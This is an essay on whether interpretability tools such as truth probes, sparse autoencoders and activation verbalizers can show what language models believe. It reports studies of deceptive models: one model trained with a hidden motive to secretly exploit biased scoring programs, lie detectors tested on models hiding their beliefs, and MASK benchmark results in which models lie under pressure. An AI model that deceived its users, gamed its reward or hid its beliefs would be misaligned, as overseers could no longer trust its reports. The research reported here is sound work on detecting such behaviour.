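In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions were the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop more abstract representations, perhaps including one of truth.

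A probe that works on both plain and negated sentences can't be distinguishing only likely text from unlikely text, because likely negated sentences are often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model judged "France" the most likely country, although it makes the sentence false. For negated statements about cities, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63.

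Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, found two directions. True and false statements separate along one of them whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, the order reverses when a statement is negated. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could have misled the earlier probes:

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
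| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe that adds the two numbers and counts a positive sum as true gets both plain sentences right and both negated ones wrong. Training data with only plain sentences would not reveal the mistake. When the data includes both kinds, only the general direction works for all of them. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

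In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a network trained to predict text would represent truth at all. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a network can predict text better if it tracks whether a passage has been accurate so far. The researchers trained a one-layer network on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

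This weakens Shanahan's argument from next-word prediction, but the direction may represent what a careful author would write rather than what is true. To predict the next sentence, a network needs information about what this kind of author would write, and careful authors sometimes repeat common mistakes.

### True, or widely believed?

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, including being true and easy to check online, being commonly believed, and being accepted by scientists. On a set of uncontroversial facts, these properties nearly coincide with truth. They compare such a probe to an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on a beach a camel.

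To separate "true" from "widely believed", researchers need statements for which the two differ. One statement in Azaria and Mitchell's data was that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which is not clearly true. If a probe classifies it as true, the probe may be detecting the statement's popularity, or it may be detecting what the model believes, if the model shares the popular belief. Both explanations fit the result, as with Davidson's speaker who calls emeralds "blue". If, for example, the model reliably corrected people who said that humans have five senses, popularity would be the better explanation.

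Researchers can also use role-play to separate them. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters who reject plain facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. They then tested eight existing probes. Many failed to identify the false answers, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. In that comparison, detecting that the model is playing a conspiracy theorist doesn't help a probe tell the true answers from the false ones.

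These results make a reading from one of these probes weak evidence about what a model believes when it is playing a part. They don't show that the models adopted their characters' beliefs, and Beckmann and Butlin cited evidence that models' representations of truth mostly survive role-play.

### Belief or acceptance?

People sometimes act on a claim without believing it. A lawyer may proceed as if a client is innocent, and a builder may, to be safe, assume that a delivery will be late. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance. Friedman and Duede object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that probes can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Like a belief, an accepted claim affects what a system does, may be relevant to many subjects, and has to fit reasonably well with other claims, so it could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein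 require.

Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. For the coding agent, the differences might look like this:

| Change to the session | If the state is a belief that the tests pass | If it is acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| New output shows that all tests pass | Strengthens | May strengthen |
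| A false report would now destroy a customer's data | Stays the same | Weakens |
| The developer says "assume for now that they pass" | Stays the same | Strengthens |

Researchers can apply a probe in each of these situations, so the objection applies to the usual way of training and testing probes, on lists of isolated facts, more than to probes themselves. But the useful comparisons come from varying the situation, as in a behavioural experiment, so Friedman and Duede are right that probes need such an experiment.

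Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Biologists studying how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals at first applied signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals come from other fish, while prey produce signals in a small area. Applying small-area signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to first study what language models do in varied conversations, with different tools and different amounts of earlier text.

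They also argue that many practical questions don't require a decision about belief. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models about topics such as a ban on single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models read about or debated a topic, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Someone deciding how long to leave an agent running can use that result without knowing whether the opinions were beliefs.

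Friedman and Duede's approach works less well when an agent has a reason to mislead its observers, and they accept that a model might change its behaviour when it detects a test. Savage's critics also showed that different credences can fit all the same bets. An internal measurement is most valuable in these cases, provided researchers have checked it in cases where they know the answer.

### Implanted facts

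One way to get such cases is to give a model a false belief on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mainly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about recent events, others were subtle technical errors, and the least plausible contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

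- Prompting: they wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each claim and kept the one that worked best.
- Direct editing: they altered the particular weights that seemed to store the true fact.
- Training on documents: they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world where the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To measure how deeply the model believed a claim, Slocum and colleagues checked whether it used the claim in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and having another model argue with it for four turns.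 Finally, they applied truth probes.

Direct editing did badly throughout. Training on documents produced beliefs that mostly spread to related tasks and survived the challenges, except for the least plausible claims. Letting a model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or word fragments), made almost no difference. The belief about gravity was less consistent, because the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

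The prompted models are the most informative about probes. They used the false claims in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Yet an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, mostly classified the prompted claims as true and the real facts as false. It did the same for claims learned from documents, even though those beliefs survived argument.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models never really believed the claims. If they are right, Friedman and Duede's worry is justified, because the probe couldn't distinguish believing a claim from going along with it. But a prompted model had only the prompt as evidence for the claim, so it might instead have believed the claim and then sensibly dropped it when given reasons for doubt. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to vary the stakes and the evidence separately.

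In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They also included 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to detect the false ones. Each probe was trained on 59 of the 60 topics and tested on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false facts. But among the claims implanted by training on documents, they missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

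Detecting a false fact with the probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe responded partly to signs of how unusual a statement was. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The model could have represented a claim as surprising and still believed it.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models he had trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. He checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and in new tasks. He compared two activation probes, a detector based on the models' output probabilities, and a judge that read the written reasoning.

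When prompts led models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability-based detector got much worse. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney notes that this was partly because he had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

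That selection effect points to a limit of every test with a "known" answer. Researchers know which claim they tried to implant, but they have to interpret what the model writes and does to find out whether it came to believe that claim. If a probe passes such a test, its results match a good interpretation of the model's behaviour. The probe can then help where behaviour is missing or misleading, but it hasn't replaced interpretation.

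### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by changing that state. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then ran the model on the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the first one, one position and layer at a time. Copying had a large effect at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point where the model was about to answer.

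Of these places, only the end of the statement is a good candidate for a belief about it. A change at the city's name probably just makes the model consider a different city, and a change at the last point directly alters its answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore shifted activations at the end of the statement along the truth direction, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

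They also found that probes with similar accuracy differed in how much their directions affected the model's answers. Directions found by subtracting one average from the other had more effect than those found by other methods. This is good evidence that a probe's accuracy and the model's use of its direction are separate standards.

Beliefs affect many things besides whether a model answers "true" or "false". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. Someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper because it gives some protection, the model is acting sensibly on a false belief. If it recommends the apple or writes nonsense, the researchers may have damaged the model instead of changing its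 belief.

An intervention can't by itself show whether a state tracks truth or popularity, or whether a model believes a claim or has only accepted it. If the model relied on a state that tracked what most people think, altering that state would also change its answers. The same is true of a state that reflected a claim it had only accepted. So even if changing one state in the coding agent altered its report, its bets and its decision to rerun the tests, that wouldn't be enough to show that the state is a belief. The state should also change with new test results but not with the stakes, and altering it should not affect the agent's other beliefs, such as which file it edited. Otherwise the developer may have altered the agent's general confidence.

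If the state passed all these tests, the developer would have good evidence that the agent held the sentence "all tests pass" true. Davidson's interpreter starts by knowing which sentences a speaker holds true. The developer would still have to work out what the agent meant by the sentence, because a truth probe measures the model's attitude to it, and the people who train the probe supply its meaning.

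## Can we tell which concepts a model uses?

To work out what the coding agent means by "all tests pass", researchers would need to know which concepts its activations represent. The clearest experiments on this question use a much smaller network that learned a board game.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4". The training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board. The model learned to continue games with legal moves. Which moves are legal depends on where the discs are, so the researchers checked whether the network's activations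 encoded the discs' positions.

They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, did badly, but probes with an extra layer did well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives their error rate as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the network was untrained. The network therefore seemed to store the board in some complicated form.

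Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different labels. Their linear probes classified each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent:

| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Always guess the square's most common state | 61.8% |
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
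| With an extra layer: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

If we know whose turn it is, we can work out a disc's owner from its colour, and its colour from its owner. Let *colour* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, *turn* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and *owner* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then *owner* = *turn* × *colour*, and *colour* = *turn* × *owner*.

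Now suppose the network stores *turn* and *owner* as two separate numbers:

| *turn* | *owner* | *colour* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

A linear probe for *owner* only needs to read the second number. A linear probe for *colour* needs coefficients that make *a* × *turn* + *b* × *owner* + *c* positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. No such coefficients exist. The totals for the first and last rows add up to 2*c*, and so do the totals for the middle two, so 2*c* would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with an extra layer can recover the colour because it can do the equivalent of multiplying the two numbers.

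If the network had stored *turn* and *colour* instead, the linear probe would have worked for colour and failed for ownership. So we learned something from the probes about how the network arranges its numbers. But to conclude that the network has the concept "mine" and not the concept "black", we also have to assume that its concepts are what a linear probe can find. We have some reason to assume this, because each layer starts by multiplying and adding activations and can use a linearly stored number directly. Still, a later layer could also work out the colour.

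Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

### What interventions add

Nanda and colleagues then changed the network's internal representation of the board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they pushed the activations at every layer in the "mine" direction for that square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it, so the network uses this information to choose moves.

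This doesn't show which description is right. The earlier method, which adjusted activations using the non-linear colour probes, reduced the errors to 0.12. When black is about to move, making a disc "mine" and making it black are the same change to the board, so both descriptions predict the same new moves.

The simplicity of the intervention is better evidence for ownership. One fixed direction worked on both players' turns, whereas a fixed "black" direction would have to be reversed after every move. Some of the network's attention heads, the parts that collect information from earlier moves, also drew only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's.

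Interventions can also show that a network stores something without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version of Othello-GPT that made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from its activations, but changing the board representation in those activations did not affect its moves in the expected way. A four-layer version did use its board representation.

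Even the original eight-layer network may combine several methods of choosing moves that rely on different concepts. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may work late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet changing the board still changed the network's moves at that stage.

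### Dictionaries of features

In Othello, researchers knew to look for a board, but they usually don't know in advance which concepts a large language model has. One popular way to find out is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Each feature *i* has a fixed direction *dᵢ* and a strength *fᵢ*, which is zero when the feature is inactive. If *x* is the list of activations, a standard version of the training minimises

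|*x* − Σ*fᵢdᵢ*|² + λΣ*fᵢ*

The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the activations. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The list of features is called a dictionary. Its features are unlabelled, so a person or another language model has to name each one, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

The most famous feature came from a 2024 study by Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of the bridge. When the researchers held its activation at ten times the usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

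This is good evidence that the feature has something to do with the bridge. But Chalmers's point about "kill" and "humans" applies too, because an active concept is neither a proposition nor an attitude. A "failing test" feature in the coding agent might be active both when the agent believed two tests still failed and when it believed it had just fixed them.

### How the dictionary affects the features

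A simple example shows why the features may not be the model's own units. Suppose a model represents an object's colour and shape in separate, perpendicular directions of length 1, and there are three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe any object with two of them. A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination. Both can reconstruct the activations for a red square perfectly:

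| | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | "red" at 1, "square" at 1 | "red square" at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Total activity | 2 | 1.41 |

The combined feature has a strength of √2, or about 1.41, because that is the length of the two directions added together. Training therefore favours "red square" once the dictionary is large enough to include it, even though the model represents red and square separately. Whether the dictionary includes "red" depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

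Patrick Leask and colleagues found problems of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Smaller dictionaries missed information that larger ones captured, but many features in the larger dictionaries could be broken down further. When the researchers trained a second dictionary on the directions in the first, a feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

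Even chance affects which features a dictionary contains. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model with the same data, changing only the random numbers at the start of training. In one case, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features.

A dictionary's features also depend on the text it was trained on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned from documents about a fictional study that the programs which score AI models' answers have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it secretly exploited them. A dictionary trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes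 but none for the idea of a biased scoring program. In earlier work, a dictionary whose training text included the documents about the fictional study had helped AI agents uncover the motive. So a dictionary's lack of a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Going back to neurons

A network's own neurons don't depend on how a second network was trained, but researchers had mostly given up on interpreting them one by one because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2023 project found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable.

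Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that better tools and newer models have changed this. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, about 90% of the responses examined had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that short descriptions of neurons help predict when the neurons will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools can, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

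If this holds up, neurons are a better starting point than dictionaries, because everyone who studies a network will at least be looking at the same units. But people still have to decide what each neuron is about. Cammarata describes one that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other responses looked unrelated, but the next word in those cases turned out to be "boat". We could say that the neuron represents the Titanic, old-fashioned sea travel, or the likelihood that "boat" comes next. Cammarata grants that the percentages depend on which weak responses count and what counts as one thing, but doesn't think the exact numbers matter much. Those choices do matter a lot to someone trying to list a model's concepts.

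### Several explanations of one network

Perhaps we could identify a network's concepts by working out the whole procedure it follows. But even a tiny network can fit more than one procedure. Suppose a network has two inputs, *A* and *B*, which are each 0 or 1. It calculates two numbers inside, *h* and *k*, and switches a light on if *h* − 2*k* is above 0.5:

| *A* | *B* | *h* = *A* + *B* | *k* = 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 | *h* − 2*k* | Light |
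|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Off |

On one explanation, the network does logic. A positive *h* means "at least one", *k* means "both", and the light is on for "at least one but not both". On the other, the network does binary arithmetic, where *h* is the total, *k* is the carried digit, and the light shows the remaining digit.

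Swapping numbers between runs doesn't distinguish these explanations, because both correctly predict the result of every swap. For example, if we take *h* = 2 from the last row and *k* = 0 from the second, the result is 2 and the light is on. The logical explanation predicts this because there is at least one but not both. The arithmetical one predicts it because a total of 2 with nothing carried is above 0.5.

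*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025) tests whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues used simple logical functions and networks small enough that they could list all the candidate explanations. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour alone, and that each part could have several interpretations. When they started with algorithms and looked for matching parts of the network, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it. Large networks trained on richer tasks may allow fewer accidental matches, but nobody can list all the candidates for a large network to check.

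*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, gives a more general proof about a common test of whether a network follows an algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change the activations that match a variable and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like.

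The result depends partly on the assumption that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from its activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself, so we credit the network with a computation that the map performs. In one experiment, researchers tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a complicated map, the untrained models appeared to follow the correct algorithm 100% of the time.

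Researchers can rule out the absurd cases by allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones. This restriction made "mine" and "yours" look better than "black" and "white", but it assumes that networks store their concepts simply. That assumption plays a similar role to Lewis's preference for natural properties, with the advantage that researchers can test whether it leads to successful interventions.

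Some research teams now aim for less than a complete explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how they interact to work that can help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Investigators need to find out why models misbehave, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A full account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a year earlier, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

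### Translation manuals for activations

A translator of this kind is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two such models together. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one point in a text, but not the text itself, and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and is trained to reproduce the activations. The closer the reconstruction is to the original activations, the higher the verbalizer's reward. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

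In principle, the two models could do this in a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "cherry" whenever the activations were about cats, and the reconstructor had learned the same code, the reconstruction would be just as good. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of reconstruction doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or even related to what the activations represent. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

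To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The prompt for the summaries asks Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. This is the principle of humanity again, applied by one language model to another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that using these summaries introduces unknown biases.

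When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the models were probably not using a private code that depended on exact wording. A code that used "cherry" to mean cat would survive paraphrasing, but another experiment gives evidence against that kind of code. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. This would be hard to explain if "mouse" had meant something else in the descriptions.

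Individual statements were less reliable. For a text about the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text didn't mention. It was usually right about the general topic, and statements it repeated at several points in a text were more often true. But the researchers could check only its statements about the text, and its statements about what the model was thinking might be more or less accurate.

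In a case like the coding agent's, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's answer. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. In a separate analysis with a sparse autoencoder, a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool replied. This supports the claim that the model worked out the answer in advance, but the analysis didn't test the interpretation of deception.

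### Whose knowledge is in the translation?

A translator that knows a lot about the world can also fill in things that the other model never represented. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods by asking questions such as which currency a country uses. The translator received activations from a model that had read a text about the country. For comparison, the same kind of model answered the questions from the text alone, without any activations:

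| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Interpretation Tuning, which trains the translator | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which doesn't | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the other model had represented the currency. The translator may have recovered the country's name from the activations and supplied the currency itself. When Li and colleagues used translators that contained facts the other model lacked, the translators made up answers from their own knowledge.

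Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method differs from these, but they concede that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on most of their tests too. The same worry applies to their study of the model with the hidden motive. AI agents that used the verbalizer found the motive without access to the training data, and the descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it had learned about the study from the same documents. The descriptions are still useful to an investigator because they reveal something the model learned, but they are weaker evidence that the model was thinking about the study when it put chocolate in a recipe.

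Simpler tools leave less room for invention, but researchers still make choices when they build them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which uses averages over many positions in text to list concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by discarding groups of activations that gave poor results and filtering out words they considered spurious. The new version was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. That is a good reason to prefer it, but only on problems where researchers already know what the steps should be.

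### Do different learners find the same concepts?

If the world has natural divisions, then any system that learns to predict it well may end up with similar concepts. We would then be less likely to project our own concepts onto a model wrongly, because it would probably share them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). Using captioned pictures, they found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model's activations and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was high or low.

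Newer results are mixed. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) learned to translate between different models' numerical representations of text without using any examples of the same text represented by two models. This would be very hard if the models had arranged their texts in unrelated ways. But Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but vision and language models still placed the same items near each other.

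John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to prove when two learners must agree. Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, see thousands of flips of a bent coin and make the same predictions about them. The coin's bias has two special properties:

- Once we know the bias, the first half of the flips gives no further information about the second half.
- Either half is enough on its own to work out the bias, at least very nearly.

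Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Suppose Bob uses a variable with the first property, and Alice uses one with the second. Once we know Bob's variable, the two halves are independent. If Alice's variable could still take two values, we could work out which from either half, so one half would give us information about the other, and they would not be independent. Bob's variable must therefore determine Alice's. If both variables have both properties, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions of this result for cases where the conditions hold only approximately.

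This is a strong reply to the worry that a model's concepts could be completely unlike ours. But it applies only where the world contains this kind of repeated information, and where the learners divide their observations into the same parts and make the same predictions, which real learners may not do. When Cammarata trained image networks of different sizes, the small ones had a neuron for cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

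The theorem also doesn't require Alice and Bob to describe the bias in the same way. Alice might store the chance of heads and Bob the chance of tails. In Othello, colour and ownership likewise determine each other once we know whose turn it is. Convergence may also fail to separate Quine's rabbits from rabbit stages, since anyone who can track one can track the other. So convergence can give us good reason to think a model distinguishes the same situations as we do, but it can't show which of several concepts the model uses when those concepts always go together.

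The developer can run experiments to distinguish some rival concepts in the coding agent. A state that seems to represent "the tests pass" might instead represent "the output contains the word 'passed'". The developer can write a script that prints "passed" without running any tests, and see whether the state becomes active. They can then change the state and check whether the agent still tries to run the tests. But if each of the 214 tests either passes or fails, 212 passes always means two failures, so the developer can describe the agent as tracking either number.

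## How exact must a belief ascription be to call a statement a lie?

To decide whether the coding agent lied, the developer needs to know whether it believed its report was false, but not whether it tracked 212 passes or two failures. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie, in the standard way, as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone will accept it as true. By this definition, an agent that gave a false report didn't lie if it wrongly thought its change had worked, or if it thought the tests would probably pass and didn't care enough to check. Any test for lying therefore depends on ascribing beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder also point out.

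### How MASK tests for lies

MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that the researchers can check. One is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. Pressure: the model gets a prompt in which a false statement about the fact would serve some purpose, such as improving a press release.
2. Belief: the researchers separately ask the model about the same fact three times, without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent.
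3. Comparison: another language model works out what each answer commits the first model to, and a program compares the results.

For the poverty rate, the possible verdicts include these:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Evasive, not a lie |
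| Inconsistent | Below 5% | No belief, so not a lie |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from 2024 and early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but they tended to lie more, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty.

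The researchers checked 150 verdicts by hand and agreed with 86.4% of them. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

MASK doesn't need to ascribe very exact beliefs. A model that thinks the poverty rate was about 11% and one that thinks it was about 13% would both be lying if they said it was below 5%. But MASK does assume that the neutral answer reveals what the model believes, and that the model still believes it under pressure. In one of the six types of scenario, the researchers don't ask a neutral question because, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompt already contains the facts. MASK then has to assume that the model believes those facts.

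### When the neutral answer misleads

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption can fail. Testing a deception detector, such as a probe meant to react when a model tries to mislead someone, requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They argue that the field doesn't have enough of these examples.

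One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The president asks if there has been a breach and if the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its word that the documents were secure, contradicting the facts in its prompt, so MASK would label the answer dishonest. But the answer began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and continued like a short story. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience, and the model may have been doing something similar.

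Smith and colleagues asked several models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger, newer models mostly answered no, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the prompts. The question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so these answers don't show that the models noticed anything odd while responding to the original prompts.

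A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen even after they wrote "You can stop roleplaying now". The same sentence almost always made it drop the characters in MASK's prompts. They infer that a plausible prompt can change Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, although it contradicts the neutral answer. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was merely following instructions, because it dropped the act easily when they had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. That isn't decisive, since an obedient model might also treat "you are Qwen" and "pretend you are Qwen" as different instructions.

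MASK can also miss deception. In another example, the staff of a church know that it has rodents, and a visitor asks about this. The model admitted that the staff knew, but made up the reassuring detail that the rodents never came near the sanctuary. MASK labelled this answer honest because it checked only what the model said about whether the staff knew.

Smith and colleagues accept that mislabelled examples matter less when the aim is only to compare models, which is MASK's main purpose. But role-play could distort comparisons too. If larger models more often recognise a prompt as fiction and play along, that might explain part of the negative correlation between computing power and honesty.

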